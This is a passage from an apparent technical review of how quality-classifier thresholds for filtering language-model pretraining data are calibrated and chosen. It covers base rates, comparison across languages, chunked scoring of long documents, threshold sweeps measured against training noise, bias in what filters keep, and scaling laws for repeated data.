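In log-odds, this correction subtracts the same amount from every score, about 4.6 for a base rate of 1%. Platt scaling can do this, but temperature scaling can't, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged when it should become 0.01.

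The calculation assumes that none of the ordinary examples are good. In practice they are often a random sample of the web and include a few good pages. The chance that a page is good is then π × *r*, which barely changes the results. A score of 0.9 gives a 9% chance, and a 50% chance requires a score of about 0.98.

A larger difficulty is that the base rate is usually unknown. For many quality filters, "good" just means similar to examples the developers picked, so it isn't obvious which documents should count as good. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes an exception. Its classifier separates the 10% of documents most similar to benchmark questions from the other 90%, and the researchers balanced the two groups for training. The base rate is 10% by definition, so a score of 0.9 from an ideal classifier would mean a 50% chance of belonging to the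 top group.

Where the category is clearer, a developer can label a random sample of pages, but a rare category requires labelling many pages to find a few examples. If 1% of pages are good, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten good ones. A language model can do the labelling, as Llama 3 did for FineWeb-Edu, but the classifier's scores are then calibrated to that model's labels.

### Pages scored 0% and 100%

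Scores from real filters bunch near zero. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* reports that a classifier trained on French scored 90% of French web pages below 0.045. The ranks listed in the paper imply that only about 2% of the pages scored above 0.67. Even an ideal classifier will score most web pages close to zero when the good examples are easy to tell apart from ordinary web pages, so this bunching doesn't mean the classifier is broken.

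Individual scores are easy to misread. A well-organised French essay on poetry scored only 0.13, but it would have passed the filter because the top 10% began at 0.045. The paper nevertheless treats the low score as a failure of the classifier. A second classifier, trained on many languages, gave the same essay 0.999. The two also disagreed about a page of grammatical nonsense, which scored 0.996 from the French classifier and 0.02 from the multilingual one. A score of 0.996 for nonsense is plainly not a probability of being good, although these pages were chosen from the largest disagreements and are far from typical.

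*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* describes even stranger outliers. Its researchers trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples as Li and colleagues, with instructions and Reddit explanations as good examples and filtered web pages as ordinary ones. Many well-written pages scored 0%, including a news-style page about fashion and cosmetics companies donating to Covid relief. Many pages of meaningless symbols and code-like fragments scored 100%, including the top-ranked page. The researchers rechecked their code and found no mistake.

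The likelihood ratio explains the news page's low score quite well. News is common on the web and nearly absent from a set of questions and answers, so *p*_good is close to zero and even an ideal classifier would give the page a very low score. The researchers suggest much the same explanation. The score correctly reflects how little the page resembles the good examples, but it doesn't measure the page's quality.

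The researchers suspect that the symbols scored highly because fastText associated code and mathematics with the good set but was too simple to tell real code from gibberish. Recalibration wouldn't help, because Platt scaling would leave the top-ranked page at the top. It is unclear how often such errors happen, since the paper gives examples but no count, and its purpose is to promote a competing filter.

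The ratio also biases the filter towards documents that are, as Nait Saada and colleagues put it, both close to the good set and far from the ordinary one. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the good examples and 1% of the web, while another makes up 0.1% of the good examples and 0.001% of the web. The first has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a score of 0.67. The second has a ratio of 100 and a score of 0.99, although it is much rarer among the good examples.

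### When the ranking is enough

The base-rate correction makes no difference to a developer who keeps the top 10% of a single pool of pages, because it lowers every score without changing their order. For the same reason, Li and colleagues' very low threshold of 0.018112 does no harm, although for an ideal classifier that score would mean that documents like the page are about 54 times as common among ordinary pages as among good ones.

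An absolute threshold is harder to defend without calibration. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) describes keeping fastText's default threshold of 0.5 to avoid extra tuning. For an ideal classifier trained on balanced data, a score of 0.5 means that the likelihood ratio is 1, so a page with that score is no more likely to be good than a page picked at random. A threshold of 0.5 may still be a good choice, but reaching it doesn't mean that a page is more likely to be good than bad.

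For the same reason, readers can't compare thresholds across filters. To filter out dangerous knowledge, the Deep Ignorance project used a threshold of 0.0105 and Anthropic used one of 0.939, but readers can't tell from these numbers alone which filter is stricter.

A threshold's meaning can also change from one crawl to the next. If the share of good pages fell from 1% to 0.5%, the same page, still scored 0.99, would have a 33% chance of being good instead of 50%.

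Combining classifiers also requires a common scale. Suppose that one classifier's top 10% starts at 0.018 and another's at 0.5, and that a developer keeps every page that either classifier scores at 0.5 or above. The second classifier's scores would determine nearly all the decisions. Su and colleagues avoided this without calibration by using ranks, but that means assuming that the top 5% by one classifier is worth as much as the top 5% by another.

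### The same score in different languages

A classifier's ranking of pages can transfer between languages even when its scores don't. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, three classifiers scored the same French pages. The cutoff for the top 10% was 0.045 for the classifier trained on French, 0.048 for one trained on several Romance languages including French, and 0.027 for one trained only on Nordic languages. An absolute threshold of 0.045 would therefore have kept less text with the Nordic classifier than with the French one, although their rankings had a correlation of 0.88.

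With a percentile threshold, a model trained on the Nordic classifier's selection had an average accuracy of 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier's selection. This 0.6-point gap is smaller than the 0.8-point change in the French result when the researchers drew a new random sample of examples for the classifier, so the two are best treated as equal.

*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) measures both how well scores rank questions and how well they match actual success rates, though for probes rather than data filters. These probes are small classifiers that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. A probe trained on English still ranked questions usefully in other languages, but the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. An average over languages can hide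 these errors, because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. Training on several languages reduced the differences but didn't remove them.

Messmer and colleagues avoid comparing scores across languages by training a separate classifier for each language and setting each threshold by the share of documents to keep. In their main tests they kept 10% of the documents in Chinese, German and French, 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, to leave about 70 billion tokens in each. A page of middling quality would pass the filter in Danish but not in German. This difference comes from the supply of text, so better calibration wouldn't remove it.

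The same problem arises with language filters. *FineWeb2* reports that the multilingual dataset mC4 used a threshold of 0.7 for every language and CC-100 used 0.5. A single threshold affects languages unequally, because a language with a close relative tends to get lower scores. This is one reason FineWeb2 uses language-specific thresholds.

Base rates probably matter too, and may help explain why the best threshold for Swahili in the FineWeb2 tests was low but still removed most of the pages. If one page in 10,000 is in Swahili and the classifier wrongly labels one in 5,000 of the others as Swahili, about two of every three pages with that label will be in another language. A low score for a page labeled Swahili may therefore be quite accurate as a probability, so the low threshold alone doesn't prove that the classifier is badly calibrated.

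The appropriate threshold depends on the classifier as much as on the language. *GlotLID* (2023), which introduced the language classifier that FineWeb2 uses, tested Google's CLD3 at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. For GlotLID and the other classifiers, it used 0.3 instead of 0.7, because the higher threshold removed too many of the fastText models' predictions. The paper also says that earlier work had not systematically studied the effect of these thresholds.

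Even for one language, the threshold depends on how a pipeline computes the score. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a dataset from German academic websites, compares two collections that use different thresholds for German. FineWeb2 requires a score of 0.82 for the whole document, while FinePDFs, a collection of text from PDF files, requires an average of about 0.4 across a document's pages. For its own main comparison, *RefinedGAW* sets no minimum and counts a document as German whenever German is its most likely language.

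### Long documents

Many classifiers can only process a limited length of text. Messmer and colleagues scored only the first 512 tokens of each document and assumed that the rest was similar. This is reasonable for judging quality, but a safety filter could miss a dangerous passage later in the document. Developers can instead split a document into chunks, score each one, and flag the whole document if any chunk passes the threshold.

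Flagging a document whenever any of its chunks is flagged makes false alarms more common in long documents. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of harmless ten-chunk documents. To keep the false alarm rate for those documents at 1%, the developer would need a threshold that wrongly flags only about 0.1% of harmless chunks.

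Suppose a filter flags a document if any of its 512-token chunks triggers it, and each harmless chunk has a 1% chance of doing so. If the errors were independent, the filter would flag 92% of harmless documents with 131,072 tokens, since each has 256 chunks. The median web page in Idahl and colleagues' dataset has only 337 tokens, but documents of at least 131,072 tokens contain a quarter of all the tokens. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a harmless chemistry textbook that triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again. If the errors always occurred together, the rate would stay at 1%, so the true figure is probably between 1% and 92%.

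Calibrating the chunk scores doesn't solve this. If each of ten chunks independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that the document contains a harmful chunk is 65%, but the highest score is only 0.1. Averaging the scores lets harmless text dilute a dangerous passage. One chunk with a score of 0.95 among nine with scores of 0.05 gives an average of 0.14. The developer has to choose the threshold for whole documents and test it on documents of different lengths.

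### Has anyone checked?

No dataset paper appears to have published a reliability diagram or an expected calibration error for its filter. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, come closest. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label 328,472 lines from FineWeb as clean or as one of several kinds of poor text, and trained a classifier on the labels. Because 86% of the lines were labelled clean, they worried that the classifier would be overconfident about that group.

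They therefore applied Platt scaling to the scores, and used 0.50 and 0.90 as absolute thresholds. After scaling, about 75% of lines scored above 0.90 and 8% scored below 0.50. A score of 0.90 is intended to mean a 90% chance that GPT-4o mini would have called the line clean. Two people who checked 726 of GPT-4o mini's labels agreed with it fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

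It is unknown whether Platt scaling turned the classifier's scores into accurate probabilities. Henriksson and colleagues fitted it on their held-out test set, so a fair check would have needed more labelled lines. They also didn't train a model on data filtered with the unscaled scores. Platt scaling normally preserves the ranking, so some other threshold on the original scores would have removed the same lines. If the scaling is accurate, its benefit is that a threshold can be read as a probability before anyone trains a model on the filtered data.

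A developer who uses a single absolute threshold can get most of the benefit of calibrating the whole scale by labelling a random sample of pages that score just above the threshold. A sample of 400 would show what share of such pages belong to the target category, to within about five percentage points.

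## How much does the quality threshold change what a model can do?

Adding an effective quality filter usually raises a language model's benchmark scores by a few points. Moving the filter's threshold within the range that developers normally consider changes the scores less, often by no more than they vary by chance between training runs. Very strict thresholds can make a model worse, but the point where this starts depends on the filter and the benchmark.

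### Two sweeps on English web pages

Li and colleagues ran the best-known threshold sweep, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each. They kept the top 10%, 15% or 20% of documents by fastText score. At the 10% threshold, they also trained the classifier on other sets of good examples.

| Good examples | Documents kept | 22 core tasks | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
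| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |

Random guessing scores 0 on the two averages but 25 on MMLU, which has four options per question.

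Tightening the threshold from the top 20% to the top 10% raised the core average by 2.3 points and the MMLU score by 5 points. The MMLU gain is hard to interpret because the model trained on the top 20% did no better than guessing. It may only mean that stricter filtering gets a model past guessing sooner. On all 53 tasks, keeping 15% worked as well as keeping 10%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't sufficiently explore variation between runs, but the effect is probably real, because the core average and the MMLU score both fall at each step as the threshold loosens. The strictest threshold tested gave the best core result, so the sweep doesn't locate the best threshold. The team switched to an even stricter one for the last phases of training their largest model.

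The choice of good examples moved the core average by 6.3 points, nearly three times as much as the threshold did. RefinedWeb, the Falcon developers' dataset, involves no quality classifier of this kind, and a model trained on it at the same scale scored 36.9. Two of the classifiers in the table led to lower scores than that, even with only their top 10% kept. The comparison is approximate because the classifiers filtered Li and colleagues' own reproduction of RefinedWeb, but a strict threshold on a poor classifier's scores may well be worse than no classifier.

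*FLUX* reports a smaller effect. Its pipeline keeps a page if either of two fastText classifiers scores it above that classifier's threshold. The developers tried five pairs of thresholds on models with 530 million parameters, each trained on 10.6 billion tokens.

| Li and colleagues' classifier | Second classifier | Tokens kept | MMLU | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2000 | 0.6350 | 26.4% | 28.9 | 50.3 |
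| 0.0251 | 0.7600 | 26.9% | 29.8 | 50.7 |
| 0.0900 | 0.6350 | 29.3% | 29.2 | 50.2 |
| 0.0181 | 0.7347 | 31.1% | 29.5 | 50.3 |
| 0.0181 | 0.7000 | 33.3% | 29.2 | 50.1 |

Before rounding, the aggregate scores span 0.53 points. Four of the five pairs lie within 0.16 points of each other, and the winner beat a pair with almost the same retention rate by 0.37. The best and worst of five runs on equally good data would differ by 0.53 points on average if repeat runs had a standard deviation of only 0.23, and Magnusson and colleagues' repeat runs varied far more than that on some tests. Although the developers treat the winner as a real optimum, this sweep therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one pair to another, except for the amount of text each leaves.

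Other decisions in the same pipeline had much larger effects at the same model size. Switching the software that extracts text from web pages changed the aggregate score by up to 2.4 points, and adding the two classifiers raised it by 2.8.

### Comparing thresholds with the noise

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* allows a comparison between the effect of changing the threshold and a direct measurement of noise. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens per language, using data filtered by one multilingual classifier. To measure the noise, they separately retrained each single-language classifier on a new random sample of examples, then repeated the filtering and model training. The last column shows how much this changed the average score.

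| Language | No quality filter | Top 10% | Top 15% | Top 20% | Top 56% | Change from redrawing the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5 | 40.6 | 42.1 | – | – | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 36.4 | 38.6 | 39.0 | – | – | 0.8 |
| Chinese | 40.2 | 42.4 | 42.1 | – | – | 0.1 |
| Arabic | 37.1 | 37.0 | – | 37.1 | 37.6 | 0.3 |

Filtering raised scores by one to three points in French, Spanish and Chinese. Keeping 15% of the data instead of 10% raised the Spanish score by 0.4 points, half as much as redrawing the examples did, and lowered the Chinese score by 0.3. In Arabic, keeping 56% worked best, but the stricter runs also had to repeat the data five or ten times, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

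Only the French gain of 1.4 points looks large compared with the noise. The researchers conclude that the usual 10% is probably too strict for French with this classifier. However, three-quarters of the gain comes from two of the eight tests. The model correctly answered 21 more of the 419 French questions in Include, a set of regional exam questions, and three more of the 83 in XWinograd, which tests what a pronoun refers to.

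The noise estimate for French is just as fragile. When the researchers drew a new set of examples for the classifier, the new model got five fewer XWinograd questions right, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.8-point drop in the average score. The average gives XWinograd, with its 83 questions, the same weight as a test with thousands, so a few answers can determine which threshold looks best.

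HellaSwag gives firmer evidence because it has thousands of questions. Loosening the threshold from 10% to 15% raised HellaSwag scores by 1.8 points in French and 1.3 in Spanish. Redrawing the examples changed them by 0.1 and 0.4 points, and changing the random seed for training the French model changed its score by 0.3. The looser threshold is therefore probably better for this skill. This fits with FineWeb-Edu, where a higher minimum score hurt HellaSwag results but helped on tests of knowledge. A threshold change can improve one ability and worsen another while the average over benchmarks stays flat.

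### When a filter keeps too little

In a 2021 paper on GPT-3's filter, Gao tested a range of thresholds and found that accuracy on many tasks rose and then fell as the filtering got stricter. This was early evidence against the assumption, held by many developers at the time, that stricter filtering of web text always gave better training data. Gao suspected that the classifier's score is only a proxy for usefulness, and that selecting too hard on a proxy eventually harms what the developer wants, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

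A sweep on medical text shows the same pattern with a modern classifier. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) trained a medical counterpart of FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 500,000 ratings from Llama 3. They tested the documents it selected by annealing a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. In each run, 10% of the text came from the medical selection and 90% from the usual mixture.

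Selecting only the highest-scoring documents produced a model that did worse than one that had continued training on the usual mixture alone. Of the thresholds from 2 to 5, tested next in steps of half a point, 2.5 gave the best benchmark results. In the rating instructions, a document with 2 points touches on medical topics but is disorganised or lacks detail, while one with 3 is coherent and accurate. The best threshold therefore let in much text that Llama 3 would probably rate as mediocre. About 28% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu score above 2.5, whereas the paper's cost estimates imply that only about one token in 22 comes from a document scoring 5.

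Ostapenko and colleagues think the top documents were too similar to each other. They found that the starting model already predicted those documents unusually well, so it may also have had little left to learn from them. Nearly all of their runs used a single random seed, and they used the same threshold of 2.5 for a mathematics classifier without repeating the sweep. Only 10% of FineWeb-Edu passes the mathematics filter at that threshold, so it is much stricter for mathematics than for medicine.

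The trade-off is easiest to see in a simplified model of image–text filtering. Datasets for training image models pair pictures with captions, and many captions have nothing to do with the picture. In *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Pareek, Oh and Du (2025) simulated 10,000 such pairs as lists of numbers, with only 30% truly matched. They trained a simple linear model on half of the pairs and used it to score how well the other half matched. They then trained a second model on the best-scoring pairs and measured how far it was from recovering the true structure of the data.

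| Pairs kept | 1% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (× 10⁻⁴) | 28.8 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 16.5 |

The error is nearly flat from 20% to 50%, with differences about the size of the standard deviation between runs (1.1 to 1.4). At 1%, the error is far higher than with no filter.

In simplified form, the error is proportional to 1/(*E*√(*Pn*)), where *n* is the number of pairs, *P* is the share that survives the filter, and *E* is the average matching score of the survivors. A stricter threshold raises *E* but lowers *P*. Halving the share of pairs kept multiplies the error by √2, so it reduces the error overall only if the average score rises by more than 41%. Removing the worst pairs easily raises the average enough, because those pairs pull it down a lot. As the threshold rises further, the two effects roughly cancel, which produces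 the flat stretch. After that, losing data increases the error more than the higher average score reduces it.

The best result came from keeping 50% of the pairs, even though only 30% were matched, so at least 40% of the pairs kept were mismatched. In some of these, the two halves resemble each other by chance. Pareek and colleagues show that such pairs still help the second model learn, so a filter can be useful without isolating the matched pairs.

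These results come from simulated data and a linear model, so the percentages don't show where to set a threshold for real images. But Pareek and colleagues point out that DataComp, a benchmark for filtering image–text data, has a similarly flat optimum on real pairs, and that training on a selected 30% of the pairs produced a better model than training on all of them.

### Why a stricter filter can drift away from its target

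Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple tested whether a stricter quality filter gives a model that is better at predicting the developers' good examples, and found that it often does not. It should if filtering works as developers commonly explain it, by finding web pages that resemble those examples.

They trained models with 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens each, from a web dataset large enough to train each model without repeating a page. They built five filters, each using a different set of good examples: OpenOrca, a set of instructions with AI-written answers; KnowledgePile, which contains knowledge-heavy web text; the mixture that Li and colleagues used; openwebmath, which contains mathematical web pages; and questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science. They tried a range of percentile thresholds for each filter.

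Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filters kept less data, except with openwebmath, where it dipped once the threshold became too strict. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the remaining pages were then too specialised. This seems right, since pages of mathematical proofs are unlikely to explain basic science.

They also measured each model's loss on the good examples, meaning how badly it predicted each next token in them. For every set except ARC-Easy, the loss fell and then rose as the filter kept less, and it was often lowest at a fairly loose threshold. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The models were therefore getting better at ARC-Easy while getting worse at predicting the text that the filter was supposed to match.

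The cause is that the classifier ranks pages by their likelihood ratio, *r*, and not by how common they are among the good examples. An invented example shows what happens:

| Kind of page | Share of good examples | Share of the web | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General articles | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Tutorials | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Quiz answers | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Adverts and spam | 0% | 70.9% | 0 |

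Keeping the top 29.1% of pages removes the adverts and leaves every kind of page found among the good examples. Keeping the top 4.1% also removes the general articles, which make up half of the good examples. The remaining pages are 98% tutorials, so a model trained on them would predict general articles badly. Keeping the top 0.1% leaves only quiz answers. The loss on the good examples would fall at the first threshold and rise at each of the next two.

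A filter that keeps pages with a ratio *r* above some value τ produces text with the distribution *p*_good(*x*)/(*Z* × *r*(*x*)), where *Z* is the share of the web that it keeps. The filtered text contains no pages with a ratio below τ, and the higher a kept page's ratio, the less common that kind of page is relative to the good examples. Raising τ also removes more of the good set, so Nait Saada and colleagues describe the filter as implicitly filtering the good examples along with the web.

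They checked this by dividing KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. The U-shaped curve was the average of the losses on all ten groups.

This explains the poor fit to the good examples but does not fully explain the rising accuracy. The embeddings of the highest-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile were also the closest to those of ARC-Easy. The researchers also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on either that tenth or the whole set, using the same number of tokens. Only the tenth improved accuracy on ARC-Easy. Parts of the good set that look like ordinary web text probably include more of its noise, so dropping them can help.

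A comparison with another selection method, CRISP, supports the same conclusion. CRISP groups similar web pages and samples from the groups to match the whole set of good examples as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the target, CRISP gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but lower accuracy on ARC-Easy. With ARC-Easy questions as the target, closer matching improved both loss and accuracy. Matching the good examples closely is therefore much more useful when they are the test itself than when they stand in for general quality.

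The paper claims that filtered web text can be better for training than the good examples the filter is trained to recognise, even with an unlimited supply of those examples. To test this, the researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web as a large new set of "good" text. They then trained a second classifier to recognise that set and used it to select the top 1% of the web. A model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the new good set. Because the new good set was itself loosely filtered web text, the experiment mainly compares a strict filter with a loose one. It doesn't show that filtered web text would beat an equally large supply of carefully written documents.

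Li and colleagues provide some independent support. They added Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and other respected sources to several web datasets, so that these sources made up a third of the training text. The core average rose by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three weakly filtered datasets but fell by 1.2 points for their own strictly filtered one, which kept the top 10% of web pages. At least by these benchmarks, those pages were better training text than the respected sources.

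Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using quality filters to remove bad pages rather than to extract a tiny "golden" subset. Their accuracy curves don't obviously support this, since most kept rising as the filters became stricter. Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They trained models on separate bands of quality scores and tested how well each model predicted the text in every band. Models trained on some of the middle bands predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may contain more varied text, which would also fit the medical sweep, where the highest-scoring documents made poor training data.

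### Benchmarks that resemble the filter

A filter's apparent benefit depends partly on how closely its good examples resemble the tests. Of the five filters in the Apple study, the one built from ARC-Easy questions gave the best accuracy on ARC-Easy. No set of good examples was best on every benchmark. KnowledgePile helped more on tests of knowledge, such as ARC, than on other tests, while Li and colleagues' mixture did reasonably well on all of them.

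*FLUX* goes much further. To build its second classifier, the developers compared about a million web pages with the training questions of nine benchmarks and used the most similar 10% as good examples. They then used the same nine benchmarks to compare thresholds and to compare their pipeline with others. The classifier never saw the test questions, but the scores still measure the abilities that the filter was built to select for, and the developers report no separate tests that could show whether other abilities suffered. The gain from adding the classifiers therefore probably overstates the general improvement.

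Li and colleagues also checked whether test questions had leaked into their filtered dataset. They searched it for MMLU and HellaSwag questions that appeared with at least one of the possible answers, and deleted the matching text. A model trained on the cleaned data scored 52.7 on MMLU and 78.4 on HellaSwag, compared with 51.8 and 77.9 before the deletion. Leaks therefore don't explain their results on those two tests.

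Training data in a test's format can also raise a model's score without teaching it the subject. Ostapenko and colleagues added questions and answers in the style of MMLU to Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine. Training on these articles greatly improved the model's results on medical multiple-choice questions, but it made no visible difference when the researchers instead tested which answer the model rated as the most likely continuation of the question.

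This could matter for Li and colleagues' filter, whose good examples are mostly answers to instructions and questions. A stricter threshold probably selects more pages with that structure, and some of the resulting gain on MMLU may come from familiarity with the format. Nobody seems to have measured how much. Comparing the two ways of asking at each threshold would require more testing but no new training.

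### What a stricter filter leaves out

Li and colleagues say that models trained on their dataset do worse on code and mathematics than comparable models, and they attribute this to their focus on language understanding. For their largest run, they added separate collections of code and mathematical text. This is a reasonable remedy when a developer knows what is missing and can get it elsewhere.

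Casual writing is harder to replace. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, which was selected for educational value, over-represents some topics, and that models trained on it fit casual web text less well. Many classifiers that use ordinary web pages as negative examples probably cause the same loss, because chat, reviews and personal stories are common on the web and often rare among the positive examples. Few benchmarks test whether a model can understand such writing, so a threshold sweep can miss the loss entirely.

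Filters can also select for unintended features. The OpenOrca filter in the Apple study gave shorter documents higher scores, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues tried to fix this by training the classifier only on OpenOrca texts above a minimum length, but the bias disappeared only when they also shortened the ordinary examples to match. Tightening the threshold on the original filter would therefore have selected partly for shorter documents.

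Some of these unintended preferences concern who wrote the text. *AboutMe* found that some quality classifiers act much like topic filters, and that language filters can miss English from some parts of the world. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) applied the kind of filter used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Neither study trained models on the filtered text, so neither measured how much filtering changes a model's abilities.

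Tightening the threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in representation. Suppose two groups of writers have scores with the same bell-shaped spread, but the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower. A threshold that keeps 50% of the first group's pages keeps 31% of the second group's. One that keeps 10% of the first group's pages keeps under 4% of the second's, and one that keeps 1% of the first's keeps about 0.24% of the second's. Tightening the threshold alone increases the first group's advantage from a ratio of 1.6 to more than 4.

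## Does the best threshold depend on compute and on the supply of data?

The best threshold very probably depends on both compute and the supply of data. A strict threshold leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it, and a model learns less from text it has already seen. Developers with large compute budgets therefore have a good reason to filter more loosely. It is less certain whether large models also do better with looser filters when there is enough text to avoid repetition.

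### What repeated text is worth

Li and colleagues' filtered dataset contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, needs 20 trillion tokens, or about 5.3 passes over the dataset. Loosening the threshold to keep twice as much text would reduce this to 2.6 passes. The choice of threshold depends on whether the model improves more from a first pass over the worse text than from a fourth or fifth pass over the better text.

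A widely used rule is to repeat training data for at most about four epochs. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Repetition gave worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs, after which the returns fell very quickly.

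Their scaling law assumes that each epoch is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. In the form given in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), *E* epochs on *U* unique tokens are worth

*D*′ = *U* × (1 − (1 − δ)^*E*) / δ

fresh tokens, where δ is the fraction of value lost with each epoch. With δ = 1/16, which roughly fits the 16-epoch result, training for 20 trillion tokens on a 3.8-trillion-token dataset is worth about 17.5 trillion fresh tokens. No number of epochs can bring the total above 16*U*, or about 61 trillion.

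More recent measurements are less favourable to repeating data. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models of the same size trained only on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24 epochs, where *D* is the total number of training tokens and *N* is the number of parameters.

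At 20 tokens per parameter, that halfway point comes at about 5.5 epochs. The 20-trillion-token run would then be worth about 12 trillion fresh tokens, not 17.5 trillion. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same 20 trillion tokens would reach the halfway point at about 9.6 epochs. These figures are rough guides at best, because they come from applying the formula to models hundreds or thousands of times larger than any Chai and Xiong used to fit it.

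The older law also can't describe very heavy repetition, because it implies that another epoch never makes a model worse. In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could check, the run with repeated epochs ended with a higher loss than a single-epoch run on the same text.

Model size matters too. For models trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the supply of text grew in step with the model, the best number barely changed. A strict filter therefore does the most harm when a developer trains a larger model without finding more text.

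### A scaling law for choosing the threshold

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) included repetition in a formula for choosing a threshold. They worked with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. One of their filters, taken from the LAION dataset, keeps the roughly 10% of pairs whose image and caption have a similarity score above 0.28. For models that saw 128 million samples, this filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million samples, when each pair the filter kept had been used about 35 times, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better.

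Their law starts from a standard curve, *y* = *a* × *n*^*b* + *d*. Here *y* is the model's error after *n* samples, *a* is a constant, and *d* is the error that no amount of data would remove. The exponent *b* is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the error falls, so it measures how useful the data is. Goyal and colleagues assume that repetition weakens this exponent. For a sample that the model has already seen *k* times,

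*b*ₖ₊₁ = *b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ),

where τ is the half-life of the data in epochs. If *n*ⱼ is the number of samples seen by the end of epoch *j*, the error after *k* epochs is

*y*ₖ = *a* × *n*₁^*b*₁ × (*n*₂/*n*₁)^*b*₂ × … × (*n*ₖ/*n*ₖ₋₁)^*b*ₖ + *d*.

The researchers ranked the pool by a quality score and estimated the exponent separately for slices of it. The exponent was −0.18 for the top 10% and −0.10 for the pairs ranked between the top 30% and the top 40%. If the half-life is four epochs, the best slice has an exponent of about −0.107 on its fourth pass and −0.09 on its fifth, so a fifth pass over the best pairs helps less than a first pass over the mediocre ones. This is close to their result, in which the best slice fell behind after the fourth epoch.

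The law predicts the result of a looser threshold by averaging the exponents of the slices that the threshold lets in and multiplying their half-lives by the number of slices. Combining the top slice with the mediocre one would give an exponent of −0.14 and a half-life of eight epochs. Eight epochs of training on the top slice alone would weaken its exponent to −0.045. The same number of samples would make up only four epochs of the combined data, and the exponent would still be about −0.10.

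The law can compare thresholds without training a model at each one, because it needs only the results for individual slices. It predicted that keeping the top 10% would be best up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. These switches come after about eight epochs of the top 10% and about 14 epochs of the top 20%. Training runs matched the predictions at the two extremes, with the top 10% performing best at 32 million samples and the top 30% at 640 million.

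These switching points probably don't apply to language models. CLIP training compares each image with many captions, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons. This is why the half-life in the law increases with the size of the pool. Goyal and colleagues also used a single batch size, and they don't know whether the exponents and half-lives would stay the same in a pool 100 times larger. The trade-off between worse text and repeated text still applies to language models.

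### Repeating the best text instead

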